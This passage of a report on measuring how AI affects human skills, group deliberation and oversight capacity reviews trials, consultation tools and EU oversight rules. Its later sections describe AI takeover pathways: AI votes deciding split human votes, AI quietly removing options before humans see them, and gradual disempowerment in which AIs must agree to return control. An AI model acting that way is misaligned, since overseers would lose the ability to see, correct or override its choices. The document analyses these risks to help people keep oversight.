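A much larger trial found little change in how people work together. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) reports that half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms received an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings for six months. In an earlier version covering 6,000 workers, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues found that people who used the tool spent three fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 25%. The tool mostly changed what people could change on their own, not what required coordination. But the typical worker had only one close colleague with the tool, so the trial provides little evidence about teams in which everybody uses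 it.

### A simulated rise and fall

Because few experiments last longer than a few months, some researchers use simulations to explore what might happen over years. *AI-human learning systems* (Anderson, Figge and Lewis, 2025) models how individual knowledge, shared knowledge and an AI's knowledge affect one another in a team. According to *AI*, an account from the McCombs School of Business at Anderson's university, the researchers based the model on earlier work with software engineering teams and ran it for five simulated years.

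With typical settings, AI raised the team's productivity to 12.5 times its starting level. After six months productivity began to fall, and three years later it was only three times the starting level.

The AI first helps members learn their own jobs faster, which also helps the team. But members then become so specialised that they struggle to discuss their work with each other. Their shared understanding of the project fades, and individual learning slows because people learn partly from what the team knows. After only five weeks in the simulation, the team was forgetting shared knowledge faster than it was gaining it. Productivity kept rising for months afterwards, so a manager watching only output would have noticed the problem far too late.

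The result depends on how the model connects individual and shared knowledge. A much simpler calculation, which does not use the researchers' equations, shows which assumptions matter. Suppose that

output = individual skill × shared understanding

and that both start at 1. Each month the team forgets 10% of its shared understanding. Without AI, members regain 0.10 a month by talking, which exactly replaces the loss. With AI, individual skill rises by 0.5 a month for six months and then stays at 4, but members talk less and regain only 0.03.

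| Month | Individual skill | Shared understanding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 1.3 |

Output falls only if AI reduces shared learning. If members keep regaining 0.10 a month, output rises to 4 and stays there. The fall also depends on multiplying skill by shared understanding, which makes skill worth little without shared understanding. If output were their average, it would fall only from 2.3 in month 6 to 2.2 in month 36. The fall also depends on how fast the team forgets. If the team forgets only 2% a month, and its learning falls by the same proportion as before, output is still 2.6 after three years.

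The simulation by Anderson and colleagues shows what would happen if AI made people specialise and talk less, but it does not show that AI has this effect. The experiment with 42 teams found more exchange of knowledge after three months, well past the five weeks at which shared knowledge began to shrink in the simulation. This casts doubt on one of the model's main assumptions but does not refute the model, because people can exchange a lot of information without understanding the whole project.

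Even the lowest point in the simulation is three times the starting level. Calculating a net loss would require comparing that point with the level of a simulated team that never had AI, at the same date. The falling figure also measures aided performance, because the AI is still running. At the accounting firm, by contrast, aided performance stayed high until the software was removed.

Anderson suggests that teams might spend more time in meetings or occasionally swap duties. An organisation could try this with half of its teams, chosen at random, and measure whether their shared understanding declines less than in the other teams.

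### The AI knowledge trap

An organisation may also need its old skills to keep the AI working. *Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) contrasts software that follows fixed rules, which can store an organisation's knowledge reliably, with machine-learning systems, which learn from past data and go out of date as the world changes. Someone then has to notice and correct their bad predictions.

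*The AI knowledge trap* (2026), a summary from the University of Passau, describes a cycle in which AI takes over a task, so employees forget how to do it or leave, and new ones never learn. When the model needs updating, fewer people can tell what is wrong with it, so the update is worse. Employees who accept the outdated model's predictions may also absorb its mistakes, which makes the next update even worse.

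Suppose a funder trains an AI on its grant decisions from 2020 to 2025, then decides in 2027 to favour projects that share equipment. The AI will keep ranking applications by the old priorities until someone corrects it. If committee members learned from the AI's rankings what makes a good project, they may label new training examples much as the AI would. A more capable AI might detect some changes itself, but someone would still have to give it the funder's new priorities.

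Gerlach and Lange's theory draws on earlier research and includes no new data. The accounting case supports one part of it, since people lost skills they seldom used. But the software never became outdated while the firm had it, because its maker kept updating it. Many organisations that use language models also rely on an outside company to update the model, though they may still have to correct the instructions, examples and criteria they give it.

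An evaluator could test the theory that relying on AI weakens a committee's own judgement by giving committees an AI that ranks applications by last year's priorities. She would count how many of the AI's outdated judgements each committee finds and corrects, then compare committees that have used AI for years with committees that never have. If the gap between them grows with each update, the theory has some support.

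An organisation could also lose know-how through hiring, even if every existing employee stayed as skilled as before. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) suggests this with an economic model of firms that use AI to answer questions workers would otherwise have taken to human experts. In the model, these firms choose workers who know less, because they can pay them less. The level of knowledge they choose drops as soon as they adopt the AI, and the new level does not depend on how capable the AI is. This result, too, is theoretical.

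### Why executive surveys are weak evidence

In a survey of 70 senior executives by the consulting firm BCG, half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations. More than 60% expected it to become a serious threat within three to five years. A third reported less mentoring, coaching and knowledge sharing, and several said that employees now ask a language model instead of their colleagues.

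The survey is a reasonable source of ideas about what to measure, but it didn't test anyone's skills. Executives mostly see finished work produced with AI. If reports become bland, executives can't tell from that alone whether the writers have lost skill, never had it or just put in less effort. If they notice staff struggling during an AI outage, they have seen a withdrawal drop, which can occur without any net loss.

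Executives may also miss a real loss of skill. The accounting firm's managers discovered the problem only after replacing the software, so they would probably have reported no deskilling in 2014, when their staff had already lost much of the skill. News stories about deskilling could lead other managers to see it where there is none. The sample is also small, so even if BCG had drawn the 70 executives at random, the 95% confidence interval for "half" would run from about 38% to 62%.

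Surveying the same executives every year would not solve these problems, since their answers could change with the news while their employees' skills stayed the same. Researchers could do better by asking managers to predict how their staff will do on a test without AI, then giving staff the test. Comparing the predictions with the results would at least show how accurate the managers' impressions are.

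### What ordinary records can show

Organisations already keep many of the records they need to track know-how, such as project files, staff lists and message logs. Using these records is cheaper than running a trial, and they can cover years, but each can be misleading.

| Measure | Where the data come from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People who can do each critical task unaided | Project files, plus a short practical check | Someone who did the task years ago may have forgotten it |
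| Accuracy of who-knows-what maps | A yearly questionnaire, checked against who solved past problems | New members lower the score even if nobody has forgotten anything |
| Questions asked of colleagues | Message logs and help requests | People may ask less because the AI answers simple questions well |
| Recovery time in drills | Decision scores and hours worked | People may regain their old score only by working much longer |

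The first measure would probably have exposed the accounting firm's problem. A list of who had recently handled the difficult cases by hand would have been very short, and the firm could have trained more people before it changed systems. If each skilled person has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, independently of the others, a firm with only one person who can do a task has a 20% chance of losing that skill within the year. With two people the risk is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. The risk is higher if the experts are close to retirement or likely to leave over the same decision.

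The count is more useful if the organisation also records why it changes. Suppose eight people in a funder's office could compare applications without AI two years ago, and only three can now. Staff lists and practical checks might show that four of the eight left, two stayed but lost the ability, and one new employee has it:

8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3

Only two of the six losses come from individual deskilling. Refresher practice would help those two people, but the funder would also have to train its new employees. A comparable office without AI might also have lost four people to retirement, so the funder should compare the full calculation for both offices before blaming the AI.

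For tasks that members do together, such as comparing applications, the evaluator should also record how many current members have done them together without AI and when they last did so.

Evaluators who count the questions colleagues ask one another should sort them by type. Suppose a committee's members asked one another 40 questions a month before they had AI and now ask 22. If questions about forms and deadlines fell from 25 to 8, and questions about the merits of projects fell only from 15 to 14, the AI has mostly saved time. If questions about merits had instead fallen from 15 to 4, members would be pooling much less of what they know. The evaluator can have two people classify a random sample of messages, with names removed, and should tell staff in advance. Staff who aren't told may move their conversations to private channels, which would look like a decline in questions.

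Time spent on email is a much worse measure. Workers in the trial by Dillon and colleagues spent less time on email, but they may have written the same questions faster. The evaluator also needs to know whether questions reach the right person. A committee that asks fewer questions but nearly always asks the member who knows the answer may be better off than one that sends everything to the chair.

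To measure recovery time, an organisation can run drills in which it switches the AI off for a planned period and records the quality of decisions and the hours they take. Suppose the grant committee used to score 62 with ten hours of reading per member. If it gets back to 62 in the third round of a drill but needs sixteen hours per member, it has recovered its accuracy but not its speed. Whether the extra time matters depends on how much time members would have if the AI actually failed.

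Some organisations already hold sessions where they could track this. BCG describes an Indian bank that holds a session without AI on the first Friday of every month, with case studies and design exercises. If the bank gave staff comparable cases each time and scored the results, it could follow their unaided performance over years, although the regular practice would probably slow any decline.

The first drill should check whether the list of critical tasks is complete. The accountants could not have listed every step their software performed, because they had forgotten some and never known about others. An organisation that asks its staff what the AI does for them may get an equally incomplete answer. If it runs a real case from start to finish without the AI and compares the result with what the AI produces, it can find the missing steps while the AI is still available to perform them.

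## Measuring the effect on publics and elected bodies

Suppose the funder behind the grant committee asks a citizens' assembly every year whether the country should spend more of its research money on rural health or on flood protection. Fifty ordinary people, drawn by lot, meet over several weekends, hear experts and write recommendations. An evaluator can't score those recommendations against a correct answer, the way an accountant can check her figures against the tax rules, because well-informed people will disagree about them for good reasons.

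She can't compare the members with their earlier selves either, because each year's assembly has new ones. Elected bodies change more slowly, but turnover can still mislead her. Suppose the 100 members of a parliament average 2.0 on some measure of how well they argue. Four years later, 40 of them have lost their seats. The 60 who remain still average 2.0 and the 40 newcomers average 1.5, so the parliament's score has dropped to 1.8 although nobody has lost ability. She should track the members who stay, and compare the newcomers with earlier newcomers at the same stage. If the earlier newcomers also scored 1.5 in their first year, AI is an unlikely cause of the drop. If they scored 1.8, the new members may never have acquired a skill that their predecessors had.

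### Scoring a discussion that has no right answer

Without an answer key, the evaluator has to judge how people reach their decision. The best-known tool for this is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen and colleagues developed in 2003 for parliamentary debates. Coders read a transcript and score each contribution on how well the speaker justifies a demand, whether the reasons appeal to the common good, how respectfully the speaker treats other people and their arguments, and whether the speaker tries to find agreement.

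The version of the justification scale in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives 0 points to a demand without a reason, such as "fund flood research". Adding a loosely connected reason earns 1 point, explaining how the reason supports the demand earns 2, and giving two full explanations earns 3.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that such scores measure how people talk but not whether they reason together. Respectful, well-run discussions sometimes leave people no wiser. AI makes this weakness worse, because a member could score 3 by reading out a chatbot-written speech they couldn't defend. The evaluator therefore needs other measures as well, and at least one session without prepared text or devices.

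| Measure | How to collect it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse Quality Index | Score each contribution to the discussion | Whether anyone learned anything |
| Knowledge gained | Ask the same factual questions before and after | Whether the facts affected the decision |
| Understanding of opponents' reasons | Have each member, alone, give the best reasons for a view he or she rejects | Whether the member takes those reasons seriously |
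| Breadth of participation | Record who attends and how much each person speaks | Whether the others listened |

The third measure resembles the "argument repertoire", a count of the reasons people can give for their own view and for the opposing one. People can score well on this measure, or on factual questions, by remembering an AI summary they have just read, so the evaluator should ask again some weeks later. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) lists other measures, including an index of how well people listen.

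For breadth, she can calculate the effective number of speakers from each person's share of the words:

effective speakers = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If five people speak equally, the result is 5. If one person says 60% of the words and the other four say 10% each, it is 1 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5. A low number is only a reason to read the transcript. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with a relevant personal story may need more time, and that a quiet member may prefer to listen first and speak late.

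Coding transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers now often have AI do it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) shows the danger that a model will overrate its own output. Three AI models scored 35 debates that one of them, GPT-6-sol, had generated. GPT-6-sol gave the debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the other two models gave them 1.95. The other two models' scores for respect agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance), but their kappa for justification was only 0.27.

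*From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) uses several models to draw up scoring criteria, then applies the criteria to debates on bills under several governments. Because the models can agree and all be wrong, the paper also compares the scores with measures of deliberation that people have validated. An evaluator who follows a parliament for years should have one model score all the debates together, with the dates removed. Otherwise, a change of model could look like a change in how politicians argue.

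### Talking to a chatbot before talking to people

The experiment by Li and colleagues, published by Google DeepMind in October 2026, used the DQI to test whether AI can prepare people for a discussion. The 1,173 participants, all in the United States, first read a short neutral text about one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. They spent the next seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Some wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All the participants then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three, with no AI present.

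Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the DQI than groups that had watched the video. The rough 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.55, so the true effect could be very small or fairly large. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had written alone, which did no better than the video groups. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start (0.38). Among groups whose members all started on the same side, scores were about the same in all three conditions.

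The chatbot's help carried over into a later discussion that people held without it. But in the fraction trials, people did worse once they no longer had the AI. One plausible reason is that this chatbot asked questions and left the reasoning to the person, while the assistant in the fraction trials gave answers on request.

The same AI model, Google's Gemma, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. If people picked up the chatbot's phrasing, Gemma may have scored their messages higher for it. A second model's scores for the groups correlated at 0.88 with Gemma's, which is reassuring, but that model is also Google's. The researchers also had people code 108 of the messages, though human coding of every discussion would be more convincing.

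The experiment did not measure lasting ability, because each discussion took place minutes after the reflection and dealt with the same policy. Participants might discuss a new policy better next month because they have learned to question themselves, or, after a year of such prompting, they might question themselves only when a chatbot asks them to. Some of the effects faded within the session. Before the discussion, chatbot users said they understood their opponents' reasons better than the video group did, but by the end the difference was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suspect that the others caught up through the discussion itself.

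A longer trial could give half the participants the chatbot before each of several discussions, then withhold it from everyone before a final discussion on a new subject. The difference between the two halves in that last discussion would estimate the net effect of earlier chatbot use on participants' ability to discuss a subject without it.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind had earlier built an AI that drafts the group's conclusion. The Habermas Machine, which its researchers presented in 2024, takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that people reach mutual understanding through communication. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works:

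1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
4. The members rank the best drafts and criticise the winner. The machine revises it, and they vote again.

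In the 2024 experiments, with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine took seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. Its first drafts weighted minority views in proportion to the minority's size, and the drafts revised after the critiques gave those views somewhat more weight.

The members wrote to the machine and never had to find wording that everyone could accept. People who only criticise its drafts might get worse at finding such wording, or never learn how, but they might also learn from seeing good compromises.

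Later work has mostly discussed the machine's design and politics. Tessler and colleagues consider how to make such a mediator fair and extend it to very large groups, and note that few studies have tested how well AI tools for deliberation work. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. None of the findings Tessler and colleagues summarise covers how participants deliberate afterwards without it. The groups' greater agreement on a question such as the voting age doesn't show whether they could settle the next one on their own.

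A first test would take little time, since the machine's users need about 15 minutes per question. Some groups would settle five questions with the machine, and others would settle the same five without it. Each group would then write a joint statement on a sixth question without AI, and both members and outsiders would rate it. Repeating this over several months would show whether any difference lasts.

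### Government tools that sort consultation responses

British governments already use AI to read responses to public consultations, in which a department publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors traditionally read a sample, agreed on a list of themes and recorded which themes each response mentioned.

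An AI tool called Consult, from the government's Incubator for AI, now does both steps. Officials can edit the list of themes before the AI applies it. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Another report with the same title (Incubator for AI, 2025) covers a much larger consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) assesses a similar tool.

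All three report an F₁ score, which combines the share of the correct themes that the AI finds with the share of the AI's themes that are correct. A perfect match scores 1. If a reviewer marks a response with themes A, B and C and the AI marks it with only A and B, the AI has found two thirds of the correct themes and added no incorrect ones, so its F₁ score is 0.8.

| Evaluation | Date | F₁, AI against reviewers | Did reviewers see the AI's answer first? |
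|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | March 2025 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Consult, disability benefits | August 2025 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Transport tool, earlier data | December 2025 | 0.75 | No |
| Transport tool, live use | December 2025 | 0.93 | Yes |

The last column matters because of automation bias. The transport tool scored much higher when reviewers started from its answers than when they worked independently. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap, but the department warns that people may anchor on what the AI shows them first. Reviewers in the two Consult evaluations spent a median of 23 and 19 seconds on each response.

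The same problem undermines the benefits evaluation's conclusion that Consult matches people at least as well as they match one another. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical themes for only 65%, but both reviewers had started from Consult's themes. If two people each independently leave Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time, they will both leave the same response's themes unchanged about 53% of the time. Even if they make the same change whenever both change something, they will agree only about 61% of the time. Both would therefore match Consult more often than they matched each other, simply because they started from its themes.

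The transport department's independent comparison is sounder, and it found that the tool generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports a more favourable result for Consult from a review of the water industry, where agreement was 83% between Consult and human analysts and 55% between two human teams. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking them.

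The tools are weaker at detecting themes that are missing from the list. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers marked 793 answers as containing some other theme, while Consult marked 47. Some of the reviewers' marks were mistakes, but others pointed to ideas the list had left out. A department that counts only the listed themes will miss those ideas, even if the AI counts accurately.

None of the evaluations measured whether officials can still analyse a consultation themselves. The transport department examined its tool's accuracy on earlier data and in live use, bias against particular groups, and lessons from human review. The department estimates that the tool has saved about 15,000 hours of work, which is a real benefit but also means less practice at reading what the public wrote. Civil servants may have lost fewer hours of practice than that, because departments often paid contractors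 to do the work.

Officials will probably get even less practice at reading consultation responses. The UK government has announced that Consult will handle major consultations without officials checking every response, although they will still review the themes and how the AI sorts responses into them. In April, Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the transport department had rolled out its tools. Its staff still read a random sample of responses to check the themes, but they don't have to check how the AI applies them.

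### AI in citizens' assemblies and legislatures

Organisers have run more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar events worldwide, according to Chwalisz and colleagues, writing for DemocracyNext, which promotes such events. Some organisers now use AI for transcription, translation and summaries. In Japan, assembly members have used an app called Cartographer after hearing an expert. Each member enters what they think and what they don't yet understand, and everyone at the table then looks at the answers together on a screen before they start talking.

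Chwalisz and colleagues argue that organisers should judge such tools by whether people's abilities persist after the tool is gone. They admit that many tools have never been tested this way, so they classify them by reasoning. They expect an AI that asks questions to strengthen members' abilities, and an AI that drafts contributions or tells members what they said to replace those abilities. The DeepMind experiment fits the first prediction, at least over a few minutes. The classification itself is not evidence, though, and one of its four authors runs a company that sells technology for these events.

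Their test also needs a control group of assemblies that never had AI, to tell a net loss from a withdrawal drop.

Legislators can use AI to draft laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance about water meters and learned only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors may still have judged it well, since AI drafting doesn't in itself make a law bad. To test whether a legislature is losing the ability to draft, an evaluator could give several committees the same policy goal and a day to write a short bill without AI. Lawyers who don't know which committees normally use AI would then check the bills for loopholes and contradictions. If committees received the drafting tool in stages, in random order, those still waiting for it would serve as a control group.

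Politicians may refuse to sit a test, but many parliaments publish transcripts that go back decades. The evaluator can score prepared speeches separately from unscripted exchanges, such as replies to interruptions, where AI is harder to use. If members' speeches improve while their replies get worse, the members may be relying on AI to argue for them. A more hostile political climate could also make replies worse, so the evaluator should check whether the replies of members who seldom use AI have declined as much.

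### Repeated assemblies, public submissions and staff exercises

The most direct test for publics is to run assemblies in which organisers draw lots to decide which tables have AI support for the first few weekends. On the last weekend, every table discusses a new question without AI. The organisers invite everyone back six months later for another discussion without AI, to see whether any difference in ability between the two groups of tables has lasted.

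Such a trial needs many tables. Detecting a difference as large as the one in the DeepMind experiment, 0.31 standard deviations, takes about

2 × 7.84 / 0.31² = 163

tables in each arm. An assembly of fifty has about seven tables, so the trial would need some 47 assemblies. Organisers in several countries would have to pool their results, or use shorter online discussions. Members from different tables also talk over lunch and in full sessions, which would hide part of any effect.

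Consultations offer much more data. If people increasingly have AI write their submissions, the texts may become more alike. An evaluator can track this with the embedding distances used for lists of options. She should first set aside campaign letters, because thousands of people may send identical text without using AI. She should also count distinct reasons. If the wording converges but the public still gives forty different reasons for and against a proposal, little of substance has been lost. AI may also bring in people who would otherwise not respond because they find writing hard, so she needs to record how many people respond and from which groups.

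Submissions alone cannot show what people could say without AI. The evaluator could telephone a random sample of respondents and ask them to explain their view and the best argument against it. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a tool for planning consultations in England that summarises people's comments as they submit them. For a better comparison, planners could show the summary to a random half of respondents and later ask both halves the same questions.

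A suitable test for officials already exists. DSIT's *Consult*, a record published by the UK's science and technology department, describes an early test in which two policy advisers each sorted 200 responses to each of three questions by theme. A senior colleague chose the reference themes. The advisers matched hers 70% to 73% of the time, and the AI matched them 62% of the time. The work took people six hours and the AI three minutes. A department could repeat the test on one working day a year, comparing staff who have come to rely on the tool with similar staff who have not.

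The advisers judged responses separately, so the exercise should also include the work that people do together. Before sorting the responses, each team reads them without AI and agrees on a list of themes. The transport department looked for studies in which separate human teams had listed themes from the same responses, and found none. Nobody therefore knows how much two competent teams' lists normally differ, so the evaluator needs several teams that still work by hand and several that have used the tool. Suppose experts identify twenty important themes. If the teams that work by hand find sixteen on average and teams that have used the tool for two years find thirteen, the net loss is three themes.

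An opinion piece in Social Europe proposes that institutions periodically test what their people can do without AI and track the gap between their aided and unaided performance as a "dependency index". That gap is the withdrawal drop, and a better AI would widen it even if people's unaided ability stayed the same. If a better tool raised the aided teams from seventeen themes to nineteen while they still found thirteen by hand, the index would rise from four to six. A department should therefore track the unaided score itself, alongside the score of the teams that still work by hand.

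## Choosing indicators of long-run capacity for human oversight

The grant committee's score without AI shows whether it could make decisions on its own, but oversight capacity also includes being able to judge, correct and override the AI. The committee could do one of these well and another badly. For instance, members might spot every error in a ranking but still approve it to avoid delaying the letters to applicants.

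### A proposed set of six indicators

No funder could run all the tests above every year. The shorter set below is a proposal that nobody has tried as a whole, and its costs are rough guesses for a committee of seven.

| Indicator | What the evaluator counts | How often | Likely cost | Part of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided score | Points out of 100 on old applications, compared with committees that never used AI | Yearly | 100 member hours | Replacing |
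| Error detection | Planted errors caught and correct items rejected, combined as d′ | Yearly | 50 member hours and a week of preparation | Judging |
| Follow-through | Errors the committee corrected, out of those that at least one member had privately marked | Yearly, in the same session | Almost nothing extra | Overriding |
| Added options | Options worth considering that members listed without AI and the AI's own list lacks | Yearly, just before the unaided decision | 15 member hours | Correcting |
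| Experienced members | Members who have decided a full round without AI in the past three years | Every six months | An hour of office time | Replacing |
| Recovery time | Rounds without AI until scores and hours return to their earlier level | Only after a confirmed loss | 300 member hours | Replacing |

The yearly tests take about 165 member hours. If the AI saves each member five hours of reading per round, it saves the committee 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 hours a year, so testing every committee every year would take more time than the AI saves. A funder with many committees should test a few chosen at random each year and keep counting the experienced members on all of them, which takes little time.

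People can game all six indicators, especially if a manager's reputation depends on the results.

| Indicator | How people could game it | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided score | Rehearse just before the test, or secretly use AI | Randomised trials with individuals |
| Error detection | Plant errors that are easy to find | Laboratory studies of individuals, pairs and small groups |
| Follow-through | Mark only the errors that colleagues are sure to accept | None |
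| Added options | Pad the list with slight variations | Experiments with individuals and teams of three used similar counts |
| Experienced members | Count people who attended but did little | One case study of an accounting firm |
| Recovery time | Pick easy cases, or stop after one lucky score | None |

The funder can prevent some of this by having someone outside the committee choose the cases and the date.

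The first, second and fourth indicators can detect differences between people or groups, because researchers have used similar measures to do so. But no study has shown that committees with good scores on any of the six indicators cope better when their AI really fails. A funder could start to check this by keeping the scores and comparing them with what each committee does in its next unplanned outage.

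### RAND's count of who can decide

Some measures of human control don't require testing anyone's ability. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look at which combinations of voters can force a decision. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision.

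A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

People can lose influence over decisions in three ways: fewer humans may take part, AI systems may gain decision-making power alongside them, or AI may control which options reach them. A five-person committee that decides by majority rule illustrates how each change affects the vote count.

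| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Two of the humans leave | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two AI votes join the five humans | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Five humans vote on options chosen by an AI | 3 | 10 | 10 |

When two humans leave, every minimal coalition is still all human, but two people can now decide what used to take three. An evaluator who looked only at who is in the coalitions would miss that they had become smaller.

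When two AI votes are added to five human votes, a majority is four out of seven. Of the 35 ways to choose four voters from seven, only 5 use humans alone, 20 include one AI, and 10 include both. The AIs cannot win by themselves, but if they are copies of one model and always vote together, they decide every question on which the humans split three to two. If each human voted at random, the humans would split this way in 20 of the 32 possible patterns, or 62.5% of the time. Real colleagues agree more often than that, so the AIs would decide less often.

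The last row looks exactly like the first, although the AI may have removed the option that all five people would have preferred. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options that the AI left out. A tally of votes cannot detect the missing options, so the evaluator also needs lists of options that the members made without the AI.

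In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and Boudreaux describes the AIs as in control by then. But a human jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury, so the number of coalitions is little use as an indicator unless we also know who is in them.

None of these counts measures skill. The seven-member grant committee gives its AI no vote, so all 35 of its minimal coalitions are human, and this did not change when its score without AI fell from 62 to 57. If four of the seven always approve the AI's ranking, the AI in effect decides every round. Moon and Boudreaux partly allow for this by recommending that organisations also assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep the necessary expertise.

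Boudreaux suggests watching trends as well, such as how often people override an AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a committee overrides every wrong recommendation and no correct ones. If a better model reduces wrong recommendations from 10% to 2%, the override rate also falls from 10% to 2%, though the committee's oversight is still perfect. Planting errors avoids this problem because the evaluator controls how many there are. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess what each new AI model might do to human decision-making.

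### Gradual disempowerment

Concern about lasting human control often draws on an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) called gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as the argument that people could lose control of society without a sudden AI takeover. AI would replace workers and economic decision-makers, produce more and more of our culture, and run a state that is effective but gives citizens little say. Institutions would slowly stop serving human interests, and the process would be practically irreversible.

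The argument depends on institutions needing people less. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how chatbot use can disempower people, explains that as humans become less central to a system, they become less able to keep it in line with human values. It expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A grant committee that uses an AI is one such team. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects values that all-human teams would not have chosen, important work could drift away from what people want.

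Skill is only a small part of this argument. People could keep all their skills and still lose influence because employers and governments no longer need them, or they could lose a skill that gave them little influence anyway. The indicators are mainly evidence about whether people could take back control. Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might not be able to: the AIs would have to agree to it, people might no longer have the expertise, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. An unaided score is evidence about only the second reason.

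There is little evidence on where a point of no return might lie. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions whose capacity falls below the level needed to recover in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These estimates come from the equations Sahoo chose, not from data about real institutions. The accounting firm that forgot how to track write-offs was clearly recovering about two years after it lost its software. But it could rely on old records and pay an outside supplier for help, and a whole society that had forgotten the same things might be able to do neither.

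Jedlička objects that the argument treats technology as the cause of change and people as passive. In it, each change reinforces the next, and nothing counteracts them. He thinks this is implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. He expects AI's future to branch, reverse or change suddenly in ways that an account of smooth decline leaves out.

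The British funding call in which AI removed half of the applications supports his view on a small scale, because a backlash led the organisers to promise to reassess them. But those applicants knew they had lost something and whom to blame. People don't protest about an option that never reached the agenda, or about a colleague's judgement gradually getting worse. Resistance is therefore a better safeguard against visible losses than against the losses these indicators are meant to find.

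According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, where the tipping points are, and which remedies work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that they also propose estimating how disempowered people are. Comparing scores with and without AI helps distinguish the two kinds of AI, and trials help show which remedies work, but none of the proposed indicators can locate a tipping point.

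### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that requires human oversight of AI. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A grant committee's AI may well fall outside that category.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables its overseers to:

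- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

These duties cover much of judging and overriding, but they concern what the system and its instructions make possible. A provider can supply a clear display and a stop button to someone who doesn't know when to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support.

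One provision bars an organisation from acting on a match from a remote biometric system, such as live facial recognition, until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Some exceptions apply for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In the X-ray experiments described earlier, pairs who searched separately found far more targets than people working alone, so verifying separately may matter a good deal.

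These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The Council of the EU gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A provider that has lawfully put a model of AI system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

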